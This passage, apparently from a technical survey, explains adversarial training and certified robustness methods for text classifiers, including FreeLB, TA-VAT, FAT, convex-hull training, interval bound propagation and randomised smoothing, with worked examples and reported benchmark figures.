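*You Only Propagate Once* (YOPO; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the weights fixed while searching for a perturbation. It adds up the weight gradients from m full passes and updates the weights once at the end. It also takes n perturbation steps per full pass instead of one. A perturbation of the input affects the later layers only through the first layer's output, so YOPO computes the gradient at that output once per full pass, treats it as constant, and recomputes only the gradient through the first layer at each step. Five full passes with two steps each give ten perturbation steps, while PGD would need ten full passes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, YOPO trained four to five times faster than PGD with similar accuracy.

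Zhu and colleagues object that YOPO's extra steps add nothing when the first layer is linear, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' code. The gradient through a linear layer is the same everywhere, so the n steps go in the same direction and amount to one larger step. For a fairer test on RoBERTa, they treated everything up to the end of the first transformer block as the "first layer". YOPO then scored 87.05 on RTE, compared with 88.13 for FreeLB. On MNLI, a version of YOPO with larger steps nearly matched FreeLB, scoring 90.59 against 90.61. Zhu and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings of either method.

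### FreeLB

FreeLB ("free large-batch") keeps YOPO's single weight update but makes every perturbation step a full one:

```
for each batch of texts with labels:
    δ = random numbers between −ε and ε, divided by √(number of entries in δ)
    G = 0
    repeat K times:
        run one full pass at X + δ to get both gradients
        G = G + (weight gradient) / K
        δ = δ + α · (embedding gradient) / (its Frobenius norm)
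        if δ is longer than ε, shorten it to ε
    update θ with G
```

The weights stay fixed until the search is over, so no gradient goes stale. The update uses the average of the weight gradients at all K points, as if the batch contained K perturbed copies of each text. It approximately minimises

E[ (1/K) · Σ max over δₜ in Iₜ of loss(X + δₜ, y; θ) ], where the sum runs over t = 0, …, K − 1.

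The set Iₜ contains the perturbations that are within αt of the random start and no longer than ε. At t = 0 it contains only the random start, and it grows with each step.

Zhu and colleagues expected averaging over K perturbations to generalise better than using PGD's single perturbation. They cite a proof that a method whose predictions don't change under T transformations may have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller. That best case may not be reached here, because the K perturbations come from one short search and are closely related. Averaging also weakens the objective, since the average loss over three perturbations can be 0.1 even when the worst of them has a loss of 0.3.

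The name FreeLB is slightly misleading, because the method takes K times as many passes as ordinary training and only one fewer than PGD. Only K − 1 steps of the search affect the weights, because training never uses the perturbation that the last step produces. On four of eight tasks, including MNLI and SST-2, the team's best setting was K = 2, so half of the weight gradient came from inputs with random noise and half from inputs perturbed by a single adversarial step.

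On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the best settings were K = 3, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.025. In the published algorithm, these settings give the random start a length of ε/√3, or about 0.12, and the two steps that affect training add at most 0.05. The adversarial steps may still have more effect than the noise, since direction matters more than length, but Zhu and colleagues did not test noise alone.

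### Keeping the dropout mask fixed

RoBERTa uses dropout during fine-tuning. If dropout switches off different units at each step, each step searches for the worst perturbation for a different network. Suppose dropout removes the first number of every embedding in the toy network during one pass and the second number during the next. The first gradient then changes only the second number, which has no effect on the loss in the next pass.

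FreeLB therefore draws a new dropout mask for each batch and reuses it for all K passes, so training still covers many masks. The table shows median scores over five runs of RoBERTa-large. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and CoLA's score is the correlation between predictions and correct labels.

| Fine-tuning | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.61 | 67.57 | 90.69 |
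| FreeLB, new mask at each step | 87.14 | 69.31 | 90.93 |
| FreeLB, same mask throughout | 88.13 | 71.12 | 91.42 |

The fixed mask had the higher median on all three tasks. The evidence on RTE is weak, since single-run scores had a standard deviation of more than a point. RTE's development set has only about 280 examples, so FreeLB's gain there is about seven more correct answers.

### Results on GLUE

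GLUE combines nine language tasks, including MNLI, RTE and CoLA, into one score. In 2019, FreeLB raised the test score of BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of seven RoBERTa-large models for each task, trained with FreeLB, scored 88.8, compared with 88.5 for RoBERTa's published entry, which was already above the human baseline of 87.1.

BERT-base gained most on two small datasets, RTE (3.7 points) and CoLA (2.4 points). It gained only 0.1 points on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples, and its accuracy fell slightly on MRPC, which is also small.

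The size of some gains depends on the baseline. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, FreeLB reached 78.81%, compared with 77.56% for Zhu and colleagues' own ordinary fine-tuning and 78.43% for RoBERTa's published result.

### The rise in loss around each example

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a 2,000-step PGD attack on the embeddings could raise the loss. They used only examples that all the models classified correctly, and chose ε for each example so that the FreeLB model withstood the attack. That choice favours FreeLB, but choosing ε with the PGD-trained model gave similar results. The table shows medians in units of 10⁻⁴.

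| Training | CoLA: clean loss | CoLA: rise | RTE: clean loss | RTE: rise | MRPC: clean loss | MRPC: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 19 | 102 |
| PGD | 436.1 | 128.2 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 54 | 57 |
| FreeLB | 7.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 27 | 36 |

On CoLA, the attack multiplied the loss by roughly 2.2 after ordinary training, 1.3 after PGD training and 1.2 after FreeLB. By this measure, PGD training made the model more stable, and FreeLB was only slightly better. The absolute rise in loss was much larger after PGD training (128.2) than after FreeLB (1.4), but the PGD-trained model also had a far higher loss on clean sentences, which means that it was less confident. Ratios allow for this difference because, when a two-class model is confidently right, its loss is close to e^(−margin), so lowering the margin by a given amount multiplies the loss by about the same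 factor, whatever the starting loss.

The factors for PGD and FreeLB are almost equal on RTE, and PGD has the lower factor on MRPC. All the factors are rough, because they compare medians and the spread is very large. For the ordinary CoLA model, the standard deviation of the rise was over 2,000 times the median.

Zhu and colleagues see the smaller rises as consistent with better generalisation. On MRPC, however, the ordinary model had both the largest rise and the highest accuracy, 91.67%, compared with 91.17% for each of the other two.

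### Token-aware budgets

FreeLB draws a new random start for every text and applies one perturbation budget to the whole text. Li and Qiu (2020) argue in *TAVAT* that both choices ignore what the tokens have in common and how they differ. For example, "great" plays a similar role in many reviews, so a perturbation that raised the loss in one may be a good starting point in another. Their method, TA-VAT, keeps a table with one perturbation for each token in the vocabulary. Each search starts from the table's entries and updates them at the end. FreeAT also carries perturbations over, but by pixel position rather than meaning.

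TA-VAT also limits each token separately. It takes a step of length α along each token's gradient, then multiplies that token's perturbation by the ratio of its previous length to the longest previous length in the text. If two tokens have perturbations of length 0.2 and 0.1, and a step adds 0.1 to each, they reach 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying by 1 and 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.1, so the gap widens. Li and Qiu intend this to allow larger perturbations for tokens with larger gradients. However, the published algorithm divides each gradient by its own length, which removes its size, so the limit depends instead on the perturbation's previous length. TA-VAT also adds a second perturbation, with an ordinary budget for the whole text, to the first.

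The table gives Li and Qiu's development-set scores for BERT-base. They ran FreeLB without its dropout technique.

| Fine-tuning | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 84.1 | 54.7 | 84.5 |
| FreeAT | 68.0 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 84.9 |
| FreeLB | 70.0 | 86.0 | 58.9 | 85.3 |
| TA-VAT | 74.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 85.7 |

On GLUE's hidden test set, TA-VAT's lead over FreeLB on RTE shrank from 4.0 points to 0.9, and on MNLI it scored 85.2 against FreeLB's 85.7. The paper is inconsistent about the overall gain. Its abstract reports a rise from 78.3 to 80.9, but its results section reports a baseline of 79.3 and a lead over FreeLB of only 0.4 points.

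Both parts of the method seem to help. Without the table of perturbations, RTE accuracy was 73.0%, and without the token limits it was 72.5%. In another experiment, Li and Qiu added the finished table to BERT's embeddings and then fine-tuned without adversarial training. RTE accuracy reached 72.0%, or 70.0% with a table from CoLA. If this result holds up, much of the benefit on RTE comes from better starting embeddings rather than from training on worst-case inputs.

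### FAT

Yang and colleagues' Fast Adversarial Training (FAT) goes back to a single step. They compared single-step and multi-step perturbations of 1,000 IMDB reviews and found that over 90% of corresponding entries had the same sign. If the entries are roughly normally distributed, 90% agreement corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees between the two perturbations. The extra steps therefore change the direction only slightly, at least for models and budgets like these.

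They also found that the perturbations of the same review in successive epochs (passes through the training data) agreed in sign on 77% to 97% of entries. FAT therefore stores the signs from the previous epoch and uses them for the next start:

δ₀ = u · sign(δ′) / √(nd)

δ = δ₀ + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Here δ′ is the text's perturbation from the previous epoch, n is the number of words, d is the embedding dimension, and g is the loss gradient at δ₀. Each entry of u is a random number between 0 and ε₀ that multiplies the matching sign. In the first epoch, the signs are random. With the team's settings of ε₀ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, δ₀ has a length of only about 0.03, so most of the perturbation still comes from the new gradient step.

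FAT takes two full passes per batch, compared with six for five-step PGD. FAT can run 30 epochs in the time PGD needs for 10. Yang and colleagues attribute much of FAT's robustness to these extra epochs, because clean accuracy levels off after a few epochs while robustness keeps improving.

An earlier version of the work, *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024), also describes FAT-I, which computes new perturbations only every I epochs and reuses the stored ones in between. This lowers the average to 1 + 1/I passes per batch, or 1.2 for I = 5, but takes more memory. For IMDB and BERT-base, the perturbations contain about 5 billion numbers. Their signs fit into 0.6 gigabytes, while the full values, at 32 bits each, take about 20 gigabytes. *ARCH* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already reused perturbations across epochs and saved up to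 70% of the computing time. To save memory, it stored perturbations for only a few examples and relied on nearest neighbours for the rest.

### Why clean accuracy rises in text and falls in images

In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.01% to 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.84% to 59.87% on CIFAR-100. On text, training with embedding perturbations usually raises clean accuracy, but in Li and Qiu's tests, FreeLB lowered BERT's score from 95.2 to 94.9 on a standard task of finding names in news text.

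Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, suggest that text benefits from adversarial training because it is discrete. Real inputs may contain misspelt words, but not adversarial patterns of pixels. To test the idea, they converted images into sequences of "visual words" from a learnt vocabulary and trained on perturbations that changed those words. The ImageNet accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, rose from 76.13% to 76.52%.

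This cannot explain the gains in text, because FGM and FreeLB add continuous vectors that match no word. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of perturbation on BERT. The table shows clean accuracy on IMDB and on MR, a set of short film reviews. The last column shows how models trained on MR performed on Yelp's business reviews.

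| Training | IMDB | MR | MR to Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 85.27% | 87.06% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.80% | 86.59% | 88.16% |
| Smoothness penalty on embeddings | 93.24% | 86.49% | 81.80% |
| Word substitutions (three methods) | 92.59–92.70% | 83.58–84.61% | 80.41–83.62% |

The discrete perturbations lowered accuracy in every case. Altinisik and colleagues think some substitutions change a text's meaning and make its original label wrong. On IMDB, training on substitutions also took about 20 times as long as ordinary training, compared with twice as long for embedding perturbations.

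They attribute the gains from embedding perturbations to "more focused" neurons, which respond most strongly to words of one grammatical type. With PGD, the share of matching words rose from 13% to 60% for the neurons linked to adjectives, but fell from 100% to 0% for those linked to past-tense verbs. In a test that used only the ten most relevant neurons, ordinary BERT scored 34.2%, BERT with PGD scored 35.3%, and BERT with the smoothness penalty scored 38.6%. The model with the smoothness penalty had the highest score here but did worse than ordinary BERT on IMDB and Yelp, which counts against the explanation.

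Mao and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on how far perturbed inputs are from ordinary ones. Adversarial images distort the averages used in batch normalisation, and Mao and colleagues' discrete perturbations distorted them less. Text transformers normalise each token separately, so perturbed texts cannot affect clean ones in this way. The explanation also fits two image methods that Mao and colleagues say improve accuracy. AdvProp keeps separate averages for clean and adversarial images, and Pyramid AT was designed for vision transformers.

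Overfitting explains why some text tasks gain more than others. Li and Qiu found that TA-VAT helped more on MNLI with 2,000 training examples than with the full 400,000, and *Small Data, Big Noise* also reports larger gains with smaller training sets. Aghajanyan and colleagues add that fine-tuning can damage what a model learnt in pre-training, which they call representational collapse. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) counts FreeLB among the methods that implicitly reduce it. But R3F, which uses random noise, outperformed FreeLB in Aghajanyan and colleagues' comparison, so preventing this damage may not require an adversarial search. A shortage of data also can't fully explain why adversarial training affects text and images differently, because it still lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images.

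The choice of budget probably matters as well. Researchers working on images usually fix ε in advance, according to the attacks a network should withstand. Miyato et al. and Zhu et al. tuned it for accuracy on clean text, which rules out budgets large enough to reduce that accuracy. At ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, or about 6% of the length of an image whose pixels are around 0.5. Miyato et al.'s ε of 5 was about 2% of the L2 length of a typical review's embeddings. Image and embedding spaces are not directly comparable, but small budgets can be harmless in images too. Kurakin et al.'s L2 step left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

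FAT is designed for defence, so it provides a partial test. With ε = 0.2, BERT became much harder to fool with word substitutions, while its clean accuracy stayed at 95.0% on IMDB and rose from 90.6% to 91.1% on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. But 0.2 is within the range that Zhu and colleagues found best for clean accuracy, so the result does not show what a larger ε would do.

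## What an embedding-space guarantee says about text

Suppose someone proves that no perturbation of a film review's embeddings with an L2 norm of 5 or less changes a classifier's answer. Attackers change the review's words, so the proof covers an altered review only if its embeddings lie within an L2 distance of 5 from the original ones.

### Is an embedding adversary stronger than a textual one?

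Zhu and colleagues describe FreeLB's embedding adversary as "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can produce embeddings that no edit could. But to be strictly stronger, it must also be able to produce every embedding that the text-editing adversary can.

An embedding adversary with no limit on perturbation size can make any word substitution, because replacing a word with embedding v by a word with embedding v′ is the same as adding v′ − v. With a budget of ε, it can make the substitution only if v′ − v has a length of at most ε. In the toy network, the word nearest to "great" is "plot", at a distance of 0.76. With a budget of 0.5, the embedding adversary therefore cannot replace "great" with any other word, though a word-substitution adversary can. The embedding adversary can still fool the classifier with a vector that matches no word, which a word-substitution adversary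 cannot use.

Miyato and colleagues published enough detail about their IMDB classifier to estimate these distances for a real model. Their normalised embeddings typically have a length of about 16. The team also reported cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For two vectors of length 16,

distance = 16 · √(2 × cosine distance).

| Words | Training | Cosine distance | Estimated distance |
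|---|---|---|---|
| "good" and "bad" | baseline | 0.361 | 13.6 |
| "good" and "bad" | FGM | 0.463 | 15.4 |
| "great" and its nearest neighbour | baseline or random noise | 0.244 | 11.2 |
| "great" and its nearest neighbour | FGM or VAT | 0.159 | 9.0 |

The perturbation budget was ε = 5 for the whole review. Spread evenly over 239 words, it moves each word by 0.32, about a fortieth of the distance from "good" to "bad". Applied entirely to one word, it covers little more than a third of that distance. It is also too small to move "great" to its nearest neighbour, so on this estimate the ball contains no version of a review in which another word replaces "great".

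The estimate assumes that the embeddings of these words have the average length and that the published cosine distances refer to normalised embeddings, and it ignores dropout on the embeddings. The conclusion can hold even if the estimate has sizeable errors. If the embedding of "good" has length 16, that of "bad" is at least 12.3 away, whatever its own length. After FGM or VAT, "great" and its nearest neighbour could lie within 5 of each other only if neither embedding were longer than about 9.2. The figures do not apply to FreeLB, because Zhu and colleagues leave the embeddings unnormalised, so their ε has to be compared with distances between RoBERTa's own embeddings.

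Adversarial training within a small embedding-space ball can still make a classifier harder to fool with real words, as Yang and colleagues' FAT did for BERT. The evidence comes from attacking the trained model, since the min-max guarantee does not cover words outside the ball.

The guarantee applies to word substitutions when the safe region around a word's embedding is large enough to contain the embeddings of other words. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves for some texts that replacing any single word with any other word leaves the classification unchanged. One of its examples uses only ten-dimensional embeddings.

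### Why a larger ball does not solve the problem

A ball large enough to contain a word's synonyms also contains words with the opposite meaning. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline, the closest words to "good" were, in order, "great", "decent", "bad", "excellent" and "fine". If the embeddings have similar lengths, any ball around "good" that contains "excellent" also contains "bad". Training on that ball with the original label teaches the model to keep the same label when "bad" replaces "good". FGM moved "bad" down to 19th place, so the ball can hold more synonyms before it reaches "bad", but this only works for words whose effect on the label the model has already learnt.

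The conflict gets worse when an attacker changes several words, because the L2 norm adds up their squared distances. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that changed 15 words in one review, including turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky". If each change covers a distance of 11.2, the review moves by 11.2 × √15, or about 43. A ball of that radius is large enough to include ten changes from "good" to "bad". Separate budgets for each token prevent this accumulation, but they do not help when an antonym is closer than a synonym.

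No ball around X, whatever its radius, contains a text with a word inserted or deleted. The perturbation δ has one row for each token in the original text, so X + δ always has the same number of tokens as X. Padding the shorter text with blank tokens makes the subtraction possible, but the resulting distance is useless as a measure of meaning. If an attacker inserts a word at the start of a review, every later word moves one position and is subtracted from its former neighbour. Two unrelated embeddings of norm 16 are about 16√2 = 22.6 apart, so a 239-word review moves by about 22.6 × √239 = 350. Replacing every word at random would move it about as far. Paraphrases often change both the length and the order of a sentence, so they have the same problem.

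Even an unchanged text can fall outside the ball if it is tokenised differently. A tokeniser normally splits a string in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution", which can be one token or four ("re", "v", "ol" and "ution"), and so can have one embedding or four. The accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion weights fell by 29.8% when they gave it randomly chosen non-standard splits.

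### Allowed sets built from synonyms

Many researchers define the allowed set of texts by listing permitted word substitutions. Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace each word with one of up to eight neighbours in a separate vector space, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. When testing a model, they also use a language model to reject substitutions that make the sentence much less likely. The attacker may replace every word at once, which gives the median IMDB review 10³¹ variants. Even a very mild substitution can fool an ordinary classifier. Jia and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but called it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

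Giving all synonyms the same embedding would make a model immune to these attacks, but chains of synonyms can link words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and those neighbours with their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A gentler approach keeps the embeddings separate and lets the adversary move within their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull of two points is a line segment, and the hull of three points that don't lie on a line is a triangle. Suppose the adversary of the toy network may replace "great" (0.9, 0.2) with "fine" (0.6, 0.1). The hull is the segment between them, with (0.75, 0.15) at its midpoint. The smallest box that contains both words and has sides parallel to the axes also contains (0.6, 0.2)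 and (0.9, 0.1), which lie off the segment. A ball around "great" that reaches "fine" extends just as far in every other direction.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, train on the hull with a method called ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination). They write each perturbed embedding as a weighted average of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms:

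v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where the weights are positive and add up to 1.

The weights come from a softmax, so the adversary can change the softmax's inputs freely without leaving the hull, and no projection is needed. The adversary takes ten gradient steps to search for weights that change the prediction as much as possible. A penalty on the entropy of the weights, which is high when they are spread over many words, keeps the result close to one real synonym. Because v̂ depends on the embeddings of all the synonyms, each training step updates those embeddings together.

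The table shows Dong and colleagues' results for an LSTM on IMDB. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate substitutions.

| Allowed set in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 ball around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% |
| Box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% |
| Convex hull of the synonyms (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% |

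The comparison is somewhat biased against the ball, because the team tried only radii from 0.1 to 1 on normalised embeddings. If the distances resemble those estimated above, none of these balls contained a synonym. On BERT, a stronger model, the hull-based method ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but cut clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. When Raina and colleagues later attacked a more recent transformer, they found no consistent advantage for ASCC over PGD on embeddings.

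Zhou, Zheng and colleagues had used the hull earlier, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020). Their method, DNE, draws random weights for the synonyms of each word, adjusts them with gradient steps, and trains on every point this produces. At test time, it averages the predictions on 16 random versions of each text. If an attacker has replaced a word, these versions come from the synonyms of the new word, some of which are not synonyms of the original. DNE therefore trains on a wider hull that includes synonyms of synonyms. Without that extension, accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB was 45 points lower than the 75.4% achieved with it. For an LSTM, DNE lowered clean accuracy only from 89.8% to 88.2%.

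### Certificates from intervals

The hull contains every permitted substitution, so an upper bound on the loss over the hull would apply to real text. ASCC and DNE don't provide one, because they search the hull with gradients and may miss its worst point, just as PGD may miss the worst point in a ball. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates an upper bound instead of searching. For each number the network computes, IBP finds an interval that contains every value the permitted substitutions can produce. Jia and colleagues applied IBP to text in 2019, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

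Suppose the attacker of "great film" may replace "great" with "fine" (0.6, 0.1) and "film" (0.1, 0.4) with "movie" (0.2, 0.3). The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the lowest and highest value of each number in each embedding. The first word has intervals of 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2. The second has 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4.
2. Add the intervals, as the network adds the embeddings. The sums lie between 0.7 and 1.1 and between 0.4 and 0.6.
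3. Bound the score, which is twice the first sum minus the second. It is at least 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8 and at most 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8.
4. Turn the lowest score into the highest loss, ln(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.37. This is below ln 2, so the network classifies all four possible reviews as positive.

The calculation certifies the review without looking at the four versions separately. Listing them shows how close the bound is:

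| Quantity | Loss |
|---|---|
| Found by an attack that tries only "fine movie" | 0.26 |
| True maximum, reached by "fine film" | 0.34 |
| Upper bound from IBP | 0.37 |

PGD and other attacks give lower bounds like the one in the first row. If such a bound is low, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. A low upper bound shows that the model is robust, but a high one may mean only that the bound is loose.

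The bound is loose here because IBP combines the lowest first number with the highest second number, although no single review has both. This problem grows with depth. If one layer copies the first sum into two units and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent and gives an interval of −0.4 to 0.4.

Other operations need their own rules. The ReLU function never falls as its input rises, so it can be applied to each end of an interval. Jia and colleagues derived rules for the multiplications in LSTMs and for the softmax in attention layers, which computes how much each word draws on the others. The minimum and maximum of a product each occur at one of the four combinations of endpoints. If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the product lies between −4 and 8. A softmax output is highest when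 its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum.

### Training a model for tight bounds

IBP says almost nothing about an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network for IMDB was right on 7.9% of reviews under the genetic attack, but IBP could certify only 0.1%. They therefore trained networks to make the upper bound small:

(1 − κ) · loss on the clean text + κ · upper bound on the worst loss

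This resembles the mixed loss in Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM training, but an upper bound on the loss replaces the loss that an attack found. Training starts with very small intervals and gradually widens them to their full size. Using the full size from the start lowered certified accuracy, the share of test texts with both a correct answer and a certificate, by 5 points. The network also needed an extra layer that transforms each embedding before the first interval is computed, so that training could fit synonyms into a compact box. Without this layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

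The resulting network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB, and the genetic attack lowered its accuracy to 75.0%. Its true accuracy against the worst permitted substitutions on those reviews lies between these figures. For a network trained on random substitutions, the bounds were 0.3% and 35.2%, so its true robustness is largely unknown. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Training took two to four times as long as usual.

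Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because the certified network reached only 86% on clean training data. Making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that a better optimiser or tighter bounds might help. The LSTM did worse, with a certified accuracy of 63.0%, probably because the bounds loosen over its long chain of calculations.

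Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to at most k changes. They took the convex hull of all texts that differ from the original by one change and scaled it around the original by a factor of k. When k = 2, the scaled hull contains every text with two changes, because such a text lies halfway between the point reached by doubling the first change and the point reached by doubling the second.

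They also compared attacks with an exhaustive check, which is feasible for short texts and few changes. On short film reviews, they tested a character-level classifier against up to three typos with neighbouring keys, which gave as many as 1.4 million versions of one review. After adversarial training on typos, the classifier was right on 74.9% of reviews under the HotFlip attack, but it was right on every version of only 25.8%. In "you've seen them a million times", for example, changing "seen" to "sern" reversed a prediction that HotFlip had failed to change. The IBP-trained classifier scored 73.1% on both tests. With synonyms, which gave far fewer versions, adversarial training scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% on the exhaustive check.

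The share of examples that IBP could certify also depended on the embeddings, rising by up to 33.2% when Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that place synonyms closer together. Their networks had only a few layers, and they expected the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirms this for BERT, where the intervals became too wide to use.

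### Certificates from random substitutions

Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many random variations of a text and returns the most frequent answer, without analysing the network's layers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used it to certify BERT's robustness.

SAFER gives each word a set of possible replacements and picks one at random for every word in the text. If an attacker changes a word to a synonym, the replacements come from the synonym's set instead. To the extent that the two sets overlap, the classifier still sees the same texts. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's set and that of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set's size. If the attacker can change words with overlaps q₁, q₂ and so on, the share of votes for any class can change by at most

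D = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × …

The answer cannot change if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2D. Suppose two words can change, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. Then D = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. If "positive" gets 80% of the votes and "negative" 20%, the lead of 0.60 exceeds 2D = 0.29, and "positive" keeps at least 65.5% of the votes whatever the attacker does.

Small differences between the sets add up in long texts. With 100 changeable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, D is 0.63, so no lead is large enough. Ye and colleagues solve this by choosing a word's replacements from all the words connected to it by the same chains of synonyms that made merging so destructive, up to the K nearest. If a chain contains fewer than K words, they all share the same set, so their overlap is exactly 1.

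| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

These figures are for a convolutional network on IMDB. As K grows, certified accuracy approaches clean accuracy, but the random replacements destroy more meaning. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for connecting unrelated words in this way and reports a case where its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

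SAFER needs only the model's outputs, so the number of layers does not matter. With BERT, it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to BERT itself. It is also statistical, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample with a small allowed chance of error, such as 1%.

The next table lists certified accuracies and the trade-offs involved. Huang and colleagues' figures come from their exhaustive check. The rows are not directly comparable because the attackers and synonym lists differ. For example, Jia and colleagues' method scored 79.74% with Ye and colleagues' synonyms.

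| Source and model | Permitted changes | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, robust model | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, convolutional network, IMDB | synonyms for all words | 89% | 81% | 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, word-sum model, sentence pairs | synonyms for all words in one sentence | 83% | 79% | 72.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, character model, film reviews | 3 typos | 79.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
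| Huang and colleagues, character model, news items | 2 typos | 89.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| Ye and colleagues, convolutional network, IMDB | synonyms for all words | – | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| Ye and colleagues, BERT, IMDB | synonyms for all words | 91% | – | 87.35% |

### Masking and deleting words

RanMASK, another smoothing method, hides most of the words at random before each vote. It needs no synonym list, because a changed word has no effect while it is hidden. If a news item has 40 words and each mask leaves 4 visible, five changed words are all hidden in 57% of the masks. The changes can move at most 43% of the votes, so a class that starts with more than 93% of the votes keeps its majority.

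Masking more words makes the certificate stronger but leaves the classifier less text to work with. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK on AG News, a set of short news items. With 40% of the words masked, accuracy was 96.2%, and for at least half of the texts the answer was provably correct after any one word changed. With 90% masked, accuracy was 91.1% and the certificate covered five words. Accuracy falls more on film reviews, because a few words can decide the label. In *CERT-ED* (2024), RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB film reviews dropped to 50%, the level of chance, with 95% masked.

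The permitted changes now include any word, so the certificate has the same weakness as one for a large ball. Five new words can turn a positive review into a negative one, and a certified model would still label it positive.

Masking keeps every word in its place, so it doesn't cover insertions and deletions, which Jia and colleagues had left as an open problem for IBP. *CERT-ED* covers them by deleting random words instead of masking them. Its certificates bound the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. CERT-ED had better clean accuracy and stronger certificates than RanMASK on four of five datasets. On AG News, where texts average 38 words, masking did better at masking and deletion rates above 90%, because it preserves the positions of the remaining words.

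Random masks can also make a model seem more robust than it is when robustness is measured only with attacks. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), a model trained on randomly masked texts resisted attacks better when its answer came from a single random mask than when it was averaged over several. Averaging should make a robust model more reliable, so the paper concludes that the randomness had mainly disrupted the attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on an attack.

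### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies mainly on synonym lists and smoothing. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines a word's synonyms as the nearest words within a set distance in embedding space, and aims to certify a classifier against every combination of them. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results, where an attacker may edit a page to raise its rank.

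Smoothing treats the model as a black box, which is a practical advantage for large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) hides random words in the input, fills the gaps with similar words, and takes a vote over the model's answers. The certificate is defined for a fixed set of class labels, so it applies when a language model classifies text. In open-ended writing, two good answers may share few words, so it is unclear how to count the votes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) had already addressed safety certificates for chat models.

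Useful bounds are harder to get with IBP in these models, which have dozens of layers between the embeddings and the output. Jia and colleagues did not know whether IBP could give useful bounds even for machine translation. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, points out two obstacles to applying Mądry and colleagues' framework directly to large language models. Tokens are discrete, and the model generates its answer one token at a time, so a change to the prompt can alter an early token of the answer and therefore all the later ones.

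## Measured robustness of text classifiers to word and character changes

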